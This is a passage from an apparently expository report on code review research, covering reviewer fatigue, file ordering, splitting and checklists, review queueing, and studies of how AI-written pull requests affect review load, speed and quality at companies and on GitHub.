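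Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. At that rate, nine extra files would reduce the odds by more than half. Files that later needed a fix were slightly more likely than others to have received comments, so reviewers may have noticed that these files were risky without finding everything wrong with them. A comment on a file shows that someone looked at it, but gives little assurance that the file is correct.

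The study also complicates the advice to keep changes small. Changes of two or three files had missed-bug rates above 60%, about the same as changes of more than 20 files, compared with 35% for ten-file changes. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. This is possible, but teams also use small changes for urgent repairs to troublesome code, which is likely to need another repair soon. Baum and colleagues' result is a better guide to how well reviewers do on small changes because it is based on known defects.

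### Are reviewers getting tired?

Even reviewers who aren't tired can miss more defects late in a review, because they may run out of time, decide they have done enough or reach harder code. To show that tiredness is the cause, researchers would have to separate its effect from these others, and few have tried.

Baum and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they had the same people do one large review after another. Participants found an average of 3.7 defects in the first large review and 3.0 in the second, but their average time also fell, from 30 minutes to 21. Dividing the averages gives about seven defects an hour in the first review and nearly nine in the second. People found fewer defects mainly because they stopped sooner, and there is no sign that fatigue made them worse at finding them.

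The results for delocalized defects also show little sign of fatigue. These defects put the most strain on memory, so tired reviewers should have missed more of them, but participants found an average of 0.66 in the first large review and 0.68 in the second. They also did about equally well on the swapped values whether the 490-line change came first or second. Before starting, participants reported how many hours they had worked that day and how fit they felt, but neither answer had much relation to the number of defects they found.

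These results don't prove that tiredness is harmless. Of the people who finished the small review, 24 gave up during the first large one and 13 during the second. Those who tired most easily may have been among them, which would mean the results describe the people with the most stamina. Half the participants finished the whole session, including the questions and the memory test, within 84 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the fourth hour of reviewing. Participants working in a quiet room at one company shortened their second review less than online participants did, which suggests that motivation affects how long people keep going.

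In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, 58% said that alphabetical file order made them switch between unrelated pieces of code more often and contributed to fatigue. Nearly two thirds either thought it might make them miss bugs or were unsure. These answers are a reason to investigate, but a survey cannot show how many defects people missed because they were tired.

Much of the confidence that reviewers' attention fades comes from research in other fields. Fregnan and colleagues mention attention decrement, the psychological term for people's tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence, such as a list of words, and remember them less well. Psychologists have also long studied how radar operators and others who watch a screen for rare signals tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on.

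Code review resembles these tasks in that defects are rare and a long change can be monotonous. But a radar operator has to catch a signal before it disappears, while a reviewer can stop, go back or search for a name. Much of the difficulty of review is in understanding the code, which someone watching for a flash of light does not have to do. Results from monitoring tasks make it plausible that reviewers' attention declines, but they cannot show how quickly or whether a break at 60 minutes would prevent it. Fregnan and colleagues suggested that declining attention might explain their result, but their experiment did not test this.

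### Reordering, splitting and checklists

If people read the first files most carefully, one remedy is to put the right files first. Baum and colleagues theorized that the best order keeps related pieces of code together and shows information before the reviewer needs it, so the two halves of the column example would be next to each other. They compared orders that followed these principles well with orders that followed them badly.

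Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but individual results varied so much that the difference could be chance. The averages were closer, at 9.9 and 9.1. The experiment had 50 participants, split into three groups, instead of the planned minimum of 60, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Twenty-six participants found the worse order more complicated, 13 found the better order more complicated, and 11 saw no difference. A better order may make reviewing more pleasant even if it doesn't help people find more defects.

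Reordering files also doesn't increase the time a reviewer spends. Moving one file to the top pushes others down, where they are likely to get less attention. The gain therefore depends on knowing which files most need careful reading. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools could show the most problematic files first, or that authors could tell reviewers where to start.

Programmers favour splitting up a change for review, but the experimental evidence for doing so is less clear. Di Biase and colleagues had 28 programmers and students practise adding features to a simple arcade game, then review a change to it of about 100 lines. The change added behaviour for one of the enemies and reorganised some existing code. Half the participants received both parts in one pull request, and the rest received them in separate pull requests. The code contained three planted defects.

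The 14 people with the combined change found 20 defects between them, and the 14 with the separate changes found 17. That difference could easily be chance. Both groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well and took about the same time, averaging 14 minutes for the combined version and 13 for the separate one. Only one person found the third defect. The result fits the earlier arithmetic on splitting, since the group with separate changes didn't spend longer reading.

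The one apparent benefit of separating the changes was fewer false alarms. People with separate changes raised one, while those with the combined change raised six. Screen recordings showed that people with separate changes more often opened related files to see how the new code fitted in, which may have prevented some mistaken complaints. The difference in false alarms was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons in a small experiment, and the researchers did not correct for that. The change they used was also small, so splitting 1,000 lines into ten parts might help more. In an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, students did review tasks better with separated changes, in about the same time.

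A checklist addresses a different problem by reminding the reviewer which comparisons to make. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such guidance helps. According to the Swiss research magazine Horizons, the 70-person study found that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. Efficiency here means the number of defects found in a given time, so a more efficient reviewer may still miss a large share of the defects.

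Older experiments with guided reading had a similar result. Dunsmore and colleagues designed a method for delocalized defects, but according to Baum and colleagues it did not significantly increase the share of them that reviewers found. In a later experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues, reviewers did find more defects per hour. Reminders also seem to have little downside. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which some reviewers could see a comment pointing out one bug. The comment did not distract them from other kinds of bug, and it reminded them to look for a kind they usually overlooked.

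A checklist could include a step for comparing the order of the values in every call with the order the other file requires. Reviewers who did this would probably find the swapped columns if they had time to open both files. A general checklist would help less with the delivery charge, because it would not include what the shop had promised its customers.

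## What happens to review when AI doubles a company's output?

Some software companies report that AI now writes most of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company, which makes the language model Claude, is giving AI more of its development work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent in February 2025, and the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but they take time to review whether or not they are useful. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that some people already see human review as a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now examines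 every change proposed at Anthropic.

### Capacity and waiting time

A team's review capacity is the amount of code it can read carefully in a given time. It is roughly the number of reviewers times the hours each spends reviewing times the lines each reads per hour. Suppose ten people each review for two hours a day at 300 lines an hour, a speed within the usual recommendations, so together they can read 6,000 lines a day. If the team produces 2,000 lines a day, reading all of it once takes a third of their review time. If output rises to 6,200 lines a day, 3.1 times as much, the reviewers fall behind by 200 lines a day. After 30 working days the backlog is 6,000 lines, as much as all ten can read in a day.

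Delays begin to grow well before that point, because PRs arrive at uneven intervals and some take much longer to review than others. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer who takes PRs in order, with random arrivals and widely varying review times. The mean wait before a review starts is the average review time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the reviewer's available reviewing time that is in use. The table applies this formula to one of the ten reviewers, who gets a tenth of the team's code in PRs that take 30 minutes on average to review.

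| Team's output, lines a day | Share of capacity used | Mean wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33% | 15 minutes |
| 3,000 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 4,000 | 67% | 1 hour |
| 5,400 | 90% | 4.5 hours |
| 6,200 | 103% | Keeps growing |

When reviewers go from 50% to 90% of capacity, the wait becomes nine times as long, although output has less than doubled. After several PRs arrive together, a reviewer who is free a tenth of the time takes five times as long to catch up as one who is free half the time. The waits in the table count only time set aside for reviewing, so for someone who reviews two hours a day, a 4.5-hour wait lasts more than two working days.

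Teams can shorten the wait by sharing a single queue. If any of the ten reviewers could take any PR, the mean wait at 90% of capacity would be about 20 minutes of reviewing time. But many PRs need a reviewer who knows the files, so each specialist has something closer to a private queue. A team that reaches its limit has to add reviewers or reviewing hours, read faster, leave some code unread, or let changes wait.

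### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company through this problem. The company is mid-sized, with several hundred engineers, and sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

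AI tools were already common by then, with a 2025 Google report putting adoption at 90%, but this company also set a public target with a deadline and put no limit on what developers could spend on AI. It gave the researchers its records on condition of anonymity and took no part in the analysis. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that time, the share of PRs the company labelled as AI-created rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

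To estimate how much of any increase in output came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because the early users had been submitting far more PRs even before they started. Suppose a developer goes from 20 PRs a month to 30, a 50% increase, while coworkers whose AI use did not change go from 20 to 24, a 20% increase. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the estimated effect of AI is a 25% increase. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because developers started using AI at different times.

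The method assumes that without AI, both groups' output would have changed at the same rate. Developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports this assumption. But a developer who started working harder in the same month they adopted AI would still distort the result. The comparison group also included some AI users, which probably makes the estimate too low. Of the 113 developers who never used AI according to the usage logs, about a third had submitted at least one PR with the AI label.

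Active developers averaged 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. In their main estimate, He et al. attribute an increase of about 46% to AI and the rest to company-wide changes. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects for starting to use AI, and one of those effects could have been due to chance. The company's reviewers had to deal with the extra PRs whatever had caused them.

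The median PR grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of PRs with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller PRs. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. He and colleagues could not measure how useful the added code was.

PRs became larger as well as more numerous, so counting them understates the extra reading. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. If everyone had to review as much code as they submitted, at 300 lines an hour, review time would have risen from about 50 minutes per working day to two hours, which is the invented team's entire reviewing allowance. The true requirement was probably lower, because changed lines can include code that needs only a glance, such as files a program generated.

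### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many PRs as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of PRs per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of PRs with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of PRs with a substantive review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to about 21%.

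These percentages make it look as though people stopped reviewing carefully, but the total was also growing. Applying them to every 100 PRs the company used to have gives approximate numbers, assuming that all the figures refer to the same two periods:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All PRs | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
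| No human review | 11 | 99 |

While output doubled, the number of substantive reviews rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore commented on about as many PRs as before. In the company's records for individuals, the median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Silent approvals and AI reviews covered most of the gap between the growth in output and the growth in substantive review. The number of PRs with no human review, apart from any checking by the developer who submitted them, rose about ninefold.

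He and colleagues did not measure how long people read before approving a PR. But reviewers who approve twice as many PRs, each typically larger than before, must either spend much more time reviewing or read faster. AI reviews may also have made some human comments unnecessary by raising the same points first. The study did not measure how many defects the AI reviews found.

Some of the decline in human review was deliberate. Late in the period, the company began sending PRs through AI review and automatic approval. The paper does not describe how the company selected them, but managers may have sensibly chosen changes that seemed safe, to save reviewers' time. People were not avoiding AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues found that PRs with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as other PRs by the same author in the same month.

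### Longer reviews and a shorter queue

After adjusting for size, AI-labelled PRs took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision than other PRs by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of review. The time from the first saved version of the code to the decision was 22% longer.

A difference that line counts don't show, such as greater complexity, explains the 20% delay for AI-labelled PRs better than limited review capacity does. He and colleagues describe the delay as the bottleneck one would expect when AI speeds up writing and human review capacity stays fixed, but an overloaded team would delay every PR, and this comparison is between PRs that faced the same overload. The estimate may be too low, because some of the PRs in it bypassed human reviewers late in the study.

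The company-wide figures are better evidence of a queue. He et al. tracked the 90th percentile of total time, which one PR in ten exceeded. It rose through 2025 as the number of PRs grew, reached about 66 hours, and fell in early 2026. That drop doesn't by itself show that reviewers had caught up.

Among PRs that received comments from a person, the slowest tenth still took longer in 2026 than before the rise in output. One in ten had originally taken more than about 63 hours. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall times fell because fewer PRs went through this slower process. Substantive reviews covered about 48% of merged PRs at their peak before the target, and 21% by the end. People may have kept commenting on the harder changes and stopped commenting on the easy ones, in which case the increase from 63 to 73 hours overstates the slowdown.

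These results fit the simple queue, in which waits grow as a team nears its capacity and shrink if part of the work goes elsewhere, even if nobody reviews any faster. The results also show why a company should track waiting times separately for code that people review and code that they don't.

### What flat revert rates leave open

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a proportion of all PRs, and they did not make up a larger share of the PRs from developers who started using AI. If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, one would expect that share to rise. Authors were somewhat more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository soon after an AI-labelled PR than after other PRs, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by about the same amount, because they were busier overall.

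This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. If the share of PRs that were reverted had stayed exactly the same, 3.1 times as many PRs would have meant 3.1 times as many reverts. The actual increase was smaller, but customers care how often the product breaks, and that can happen more often each month even if each change is no more likely to cause it.

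A revert also happens only after somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change. Programmers often write a correction instead. At this company, the estimated number of bug-fix PRs per developer rose 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all PRs. He and colleagues could not tell whether those PRs fixed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. Part of the increase may come from the way AI tools title their PRs, because the researchers sorted PRs by title. The revert count also does not show whether AI had written the code that was undone.

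Reverts are an especially poor measure of the problems reviewers find most often, because developers rarely revert a working feature for being hard to understand or change. Such code causes difficulties later, and the study had little time to capture them because the share of AI-labelled PRs rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026.

The rate may also have stayed flat because AI reviewers caught the defects that people would have caught, or because the company skipped human review mainly for low-risk changes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need data on how many defects each kind of review missed, or at least data linking failures in the running product to the PRs that caused them. He and colleagues had neither.

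### How far one company's experience applies

The study has a comparison group for output but none for review. The researchers could compare developers who started using AI in a given month with those who didn't, but everyone shared the same pool of reviewers and the same rules. They therefore describe how review changed but don't estimate how much of the change AI caused. The timing and the arithmetic strongly suggest that the extra PRs mattered, but a manager who already wanted more automatic approval might have introduced it anyway.

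The outcome would probably be different at companies with stricter approval rules. A bank that requires a colleague to approve every change could not let its human coverage fall to 68%. With the same increase in PRs, it would have longer queues, more silent approvals or a limit on how much code its developers submit.

The company was also unusually well placed to increase its output. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. A company with mostly old code may get fewer extra PRs from AI, which would strain its reviewers less. But old code may take longer to review, so the strain might not shrink as much as the number of extra PRs.

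### From written code to released software

Other data show whether increases in code reach users, although none of them measure review as directly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They then estimated the effect of three kinds of tool, namely autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone. The combined effect about six months after adoption was very different at each stage of the work:

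| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| PRs created | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These are averages of each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two raises the average more than someone who goes from 100 to 110. The effects were smaller for people who already wrote a lot of code. For the most active quarter of developers, the increases in commits from the three kinds of tool add up to about 90%, compared with 180% overall.

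Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effects to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as checking it. How much an increase in one stage's output raises the next stage's output depends on how easily the extra output can substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean the two are needed in fixed proportions and higher values mean that one can more easily make up for a shortage of the other.

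With an elasticity of 0.25 and constant human effort, multiplying the previous stage's output by *A* multiplies the next stage's output by [*θA*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3), where *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises for each 1% increase in the previous stage's output. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

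Review may be one bottleneck, but it can explain only part of the pattern. Lines of code grew about seven times as much as PRs, and that gap arose before any reviewer received a PR. Agents may write longer code for the same task, or programmers may discard much of what agents write. Review could contribute to the gap between PRs and releases, but that gap could also arise if projects kept releasing once a month, for example, and put more changes into each release. The release estimate covers only the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tools, and all the data come from public projects.

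In the model, when AI partly automates a stage, the AI's work is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it. The company that He and colleagues studied avoided this kind of limit by accepting about a third of its PRs without human review, and merged PRs per engineer rose 2.3 times. Scarce reviewers may therefore hold output down only where an organisation requires human review.

*The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), a report by CircleCI, which runs automatic tests for software teams, also found that activity rose more before merging than after it. The report used 28 million sets of test runs from September 2025. The median team's daily runs on feature branches, the separate copies where people develop changes, rose 15.2% from the year before. Its runs on the main branch, which holds the shared code, fell 6.8%. Teams at the 90th percentile had 49.3% more runs on feature branches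 but only 1% more on the main branch. At the 95th percentile, runs rose 85.1% on feature branches and 26.2% on the main branch.

CircleCI concludes that most teams have trouble reviewing, testing and merging what AI writes. But it sells tools for testing, and it counted test runs, not reviews. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that a run is neither a deployment nor a finished feature. An agent that tests the same change five times adds five runs to the feature branch, even if a reviewer approves the change immediately. A team that merges several changes together may have fewer runs on its main branch without delivering less.

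The gap had narrowed by March 2026. In CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), the median team's runs on feature branches were up 7.7% from the previous March, and runs on the main branch were flat. The 20 organisations with the most activity on their main branches increased that activity by 72%. That increase is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of reviewers, unless those organisations found more review capacity or, like the company in He and colleagues' study, stopped using people for some of the review work.

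The business-software company Salesforce reports signs of strain after a much smaller rise in output. Appajodu and Boyapati, in *Scaling Code Reviews*, write that code volume there rose by about 30% and that PRs regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviews took longer each quarter. But the time spent reviewing the largest PRs levelled off or fell, which the two engineers took as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with them.

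In the simple queue, a 30% increase takes a reviewer from 70% of capacity to 91% and makes the wait more than four times as long. But Appajodu and Boyapati give no review times or numbers of PRs, and their article promotes Prizm, the review tool that Salesforce built in response. The levelling-off may have occurred because the largest PRs contained more generated files that needed little attention. If not, reviewers were probably reading faster or skipping code, which is more worrying than the longer waits.

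## Is AI-written code harder to review than code written by people?

People who call AI-written code harder to review may mean that there is more of it, that each change is larger, or that each line takes more effort to judge. All three increase review time. Suppose a team submits 1.5 times as many pull requests as before, each 1.5 times as long, and its reviewers have to read 20% more slowly to understand the code equally well. The team then needs about 2.8 times as many hours of review (1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 0.8). Extra reviewers would help in all three cases, but splitting changes into smaller ones does little when the individual lines are hard to understand.

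There is good evidence, including the company records that He and colleagues studied, that AI increases the amount of code to review. The evidence on PR size is mixed. PRs at that company grew as AI use spread, but Agarwal and colleagues found that studies of public projects disagree. Some report that agents' PRs are larger than people's, and others that they are smaller and more focused.

It is much harder to establish whether each line of AI-written code takes more effort to review. At He and colleagues' company, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to review than others of the same size. This suggests that each line does take more effort, but one company's review times cannot show why.

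Difficulty of review is also separate from correctness. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, point out that a correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains its purpose or shows how they tested it, while an unfinished change can be easy to review if the author is clear about what it should do and where the doubts are. The 239 practitioners they surveyed in 31 countries did not reject PRs merely because AI had written them. Their willingness to review depended more on whether the change had a limited scope and a reason that made sense for the project, and whether a person would answer questions and maintain the code later.

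### What could make a line harder to judge

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code, and then surveyed 2,590 others there. The paper does not name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft.

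Several interviewees described code that looked right and passed its tests but was subtly wrong. In one case, the AI's change fixed the reported problem but would have spoiled the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, and the team noticed only after accepting it. The delivery charge could go wrong in the same way. An agent might write a tidy, clearly commented function that applies the 50-euro threshold before discounts, when the shop had promised to apply it afterwards. The agent's tests would still pass if they contained the same mistake.

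Research on AI-written code suggests that its appearance can mislead reviewers. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared programs written by people with programs written by three language models. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human code was more complex and had more maintainability problems. A reviewer who reads complicated code most closely could therefore miss some of the most serious mistakes. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) also describes generated code as often compact and regular, but warns that overall comparisons of AI and human code hide large differences between programming languages and between models.

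Reviewers may also be unable to find out why the code was written the way it was. An author who wrote a change by hand can usually explain it. One of Newman's interviewees described asking authors about a choice and being told that the AI had made it and they had left it alone. Another often found code for situations that might never arise, and when asked, the author said they hadn't meant to add it. If the reviewer doesn't ask, the team has to maintain code that nobody meant to add.

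Duplicated functions are a related problem. An agent that doesn't find an existing function may write a new one that does the same job. The new function can be flawless by itself, so a reviewer will object only if they know about the old one, which is in a file the PR doesn't show. As with the delocalized defects in Baum and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer needs information from two places. One interviewee worked in a repository of more than 22,000 projects, where AI may miss another project's solution to the same problem.

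Finally, AI makes it harder for reviewers to judge how closely to read a change. They used to read a colleague's code less closely if it usually worked. If they don't know how much of a change that colleague wrote or checked, the colleague's track record is little help. One interviewee now felt obliged to read every PR as carefully as if an intern had written it, which takes longer even when the code is good.

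These problems could affect reviews in quite different ways. The theory that Agarwal and colleagues built from programmers' writings separates four possible reactions, which lead to different speeds and results:

| What reviewers do | Speed of review | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Skim because they have too much to read | Faster | Lower |
| Relax because the code looks polished | Faster | Lower |
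| Distrust AI-written code and read it closely | Slower | Higher |
| Try to work out a purpose that nobody recorded | Slower | Lower |

A long review could therefore be a good sign or a bad one. Reviewers at He and colleagues' company may have caught more defects than usual if they spent the extra 20% of time because they distrusted the code, but fewer if they spent it puzzling over missing explanations. Reviewers can also react in several of these ways at once, and the effects on speed may cancel out.

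### What developers at one company report

Newman and colleagues ran their survey from late July to late August 2026. They emailed 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on code at the company, and about 9% gave usable answers. The typical respondent had ten years' experience and spent six to ten hours a week reviewing.

To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each person only some of the questions. Questions comparing current reviews with those from before authors used AI went only to people who had worked in both periods. Between 282 and 317 people answered each question below. The remaining respondents reported no change.

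| Reviewer's experience | More often | Less often | Statistically clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% | Yes, more |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | Yes, more |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% | Yes, more |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% | Yes, more |
| A poorly explained change took extra time | 42% | 25% | Yes, more |
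| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% | Yes, more |
| The code duplicated something that already existed | 39% | 26% | Uncertain |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% | No |
| The code broke the project's conventions | 33% | 34% | No |
| The same mistakes appeared in many PRs | 24% | 32% | Yes, less |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% | Yes, less |

The clearest complaint was about size, with 47% of respondents saying that the PRs they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Subtle errors and authors who can't explain their changes also seem to have become more common, but respondents were more divided on these, and only about a quarter encountered either problem at least half the time.

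Reviewing has also become more tiring for many people. Of the 322 who answered questions on this, 56% said it drained them more than before and 24% disagreed. Just over half (53%) said they had less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed. On another question, 56% of 825 people said it had become harder to keep up with the amount and pace of code, and 22% said it had become easier.

The results suggest that AI has not made every part of review worse. Respondents reported no clear change in breaches of convention, although one might expect an agent unfamiliar with a project to commit more of them. They saw repeated mistakes less often. They also saw fewer replies or revisions that failed to address the reviewer's comments: 31% saw these less often and 24% more often.

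The interviewees had said the opposite about repeated mistakes and ignored comments. Newman and colleagues suggest this is because they picked interviewees with heavy review loads, some of whom worked in a repository with a lot of old code, where developers said AI was less reliable. The survey better reflects the typical developer's experience, though the people who do most of the reviewing may have more in common with the interviewees.

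The answers about explanations also seem to conflict, because they say that descriptions have improved but that authors are less able to justify what they submit. Both could be true if AI writes a fuller description than a busy programmer would and the author understands the change less well. Interviewees complained that AI descriptions often say what changed but not why. In the survey, about as many people said they lacked information about the author's intent more often as said they lacked it less often.

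Most respondents (71%) said their reviews now focused more on design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. This can be an improvement, because some interviewees trusted AI to remove small errors and had more time for larger questions. Others paid less attention to details because there was too much code to read. In addition, 44% of respondents said code authors now discussed designs with reviewers less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Some of the extra attention to design may therefore go to problems the team would once have settled before coding began.

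Reviewers may also lose some of the other benefits of review. Of those asked, 62% said that talking to authors felt less like mentoring than before. On whether review had become less useful for keeping up with how the code works, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed.

All these answers are perceptions. Newman and colleagues did not measure how many defects reviewers found or how long they read, and respondents had to remember what reviewing was like before AI. Reviewers can be wrong about what affects their reviews. Most participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment thought a defect's position had made no difference to them, but for one defect it clearly did. Reviewers also cannot report subtle errors they never noticed.

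The survey also compared two periods, rather than AI-written and human-written code from the same period. Someone who reviews twice as many PRs may see twice as many subtle errors even if the code is no worse. The increase in PRs can't explain every answer, because some problems became less common as the number of PRs grew, but it is a reason to look at what happens to individual PRs.

### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

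Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests (PRs) that coding agents submitted on GitHub. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), it contains 932,791 PRs, identified from signs such as the agent's account name or a label on the PR. A smaller set with fuller records has 33,596 PRs from 2,807 fairly popular repositories. Nearly two thirds of these came from OpenAI's agent Codex and only 459 from Anthropic's Claude Code, so an average across the smaller set mostly reflects Codex.

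Acceptance rates for agent pull requests (PRs) vary with the sample. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and found that projects accepted 6,774 of 11,048 completed agent PRs, or 61%. *VeeReview* (2026) cites another AIDev study in which projects rejected 46% of the fixes agents proposed. Neither figure includes a comparison with human-written code.

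*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared PRs made with Claude Code to PRs written by people. Projects accepted 83.8% of the agent's PRs and 91.0% of the human ones. The agent's PRs needed revision about as often, and the revisions were of similar size. If the agent's code had been much harder to get right in review, its PRs would probably have needed more rounds of revision or larger changes, although reviewers who missed mistakes would not have asked for corrections.

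A rejection is also weak evidence of how hard the code was to read. In a study by Ehsani and colleagues, most rejected agent PRs had failed their tests, duplicated another PR or been abandoned by reviewers. A reviewer might abandon a PR because it is confusing or because nobody needed the change.

The evidence on comments is less consistent. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 2,860 public repositories and found that half of agent-written PRs had no review comments, compared with 38% of human-written ones. Agents' PRs also had fewer comments for their size. The median time to merge agents' PRs rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026, while the median for human-written PRs rose from about five hours to eight.

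Fast reviews with little discussion could mean that agents got the easier tasks, that the developer using the agent had already checked the code, or that reviewers were less careful because the code looked polished. The records don't show which of these explanations apply. Projects seem to have skipped review selectively. Those that merged some PRs without review did this with 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

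*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that, in the repositories it examined, about a quarter of people's comments on agent-written PRs were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, rather than reviews. For human-written PRs, the share was under 2%. Excluding these instructions and other commands to automatic tools, reviewed agent PRs averaged about 0.6 human comments each, and reviewed human PRs averaged about 1.1. Many of the remaining comments were probably brief, since the researchers also counted remarks such as "done" and "thanks".

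Other data suggest that AI-written code needs more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-labelled PRs received slightly more comments but no more rounds. These results can be consistent with the thin reviews on GitHub, because if reviewers approve many agent PRs without discussion, the ones they do discuss may be harder.

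### Do agents overlook more of the existing code?

If agents miss existing functions more often than people do, reviewers should have to point out those functions more often in agents' code. The difference should be largest in big repositories, where an agent is likely to see a smaller share of the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) tested whether reviewers' comments fit this pattern.

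Farrag wrote a program that picked out function and file names from review comments and looked them up in the repository. It counted a comment if the named item existed before the PR and was in code that the PR had not changed. In one counted comment, a reviewer told an agent to use a function called `rootedParentOf`, which was already in another file.

Of 92,042 comments on agent-written pull requests in 2,034 repositories, 6.5% named existing code outside the change. A search for the same names in an unrelated repository of similar size found matches for only 1.1% of comments, so coincidence explains little of the result. The odds that a comment named code outside the change were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository.

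The same was true for people's PRs. In repositories with both kinds, each tenfold increase in size went with 40% higher odds for agents' PRs and 41% for people's. In Farrag's main comparison, which allowed for other differences between repositories, the odds rose 15% more steeply for agents' PRs. He had decided beforehand that a difference under 25% would be too small to matter, and the result only just met that test because the upper end of the relevant uncertainty range was 24.9%.

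When Farrag compared PRs reviewed in the same repository and month, the difference fell to 6% and could have been due to chance. Some other analyses gave a larger gap, mainly in small and medium-sized repositories. He concluded that the evidence does not establish a reliable difference between agents and people. Larger repositories contain more existing code to mention, which could explain the pattern for both agents and people.

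This counts against the idea that big repositories are a special problem for agents, but agents may still duplicate more code than people do. Reviewers don't comment on duplicates they don't notice. The program also missed more than half of the relevant comments, and it missed them more often on people's PRs. The human group consisted of PRs without visible signs of AI, so some authors may still have used it.

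Farrag also describes Huang and colleagues' study of one Python project, where agents often ignored chances to reuse existing code. Reviewers nevertheless reacted more neutrally or positively to the agents' contributions than to people's. If reviewers elsewhere react the same way, their comments will understate the amount of duplication.

### Why defect counts don't settle the question

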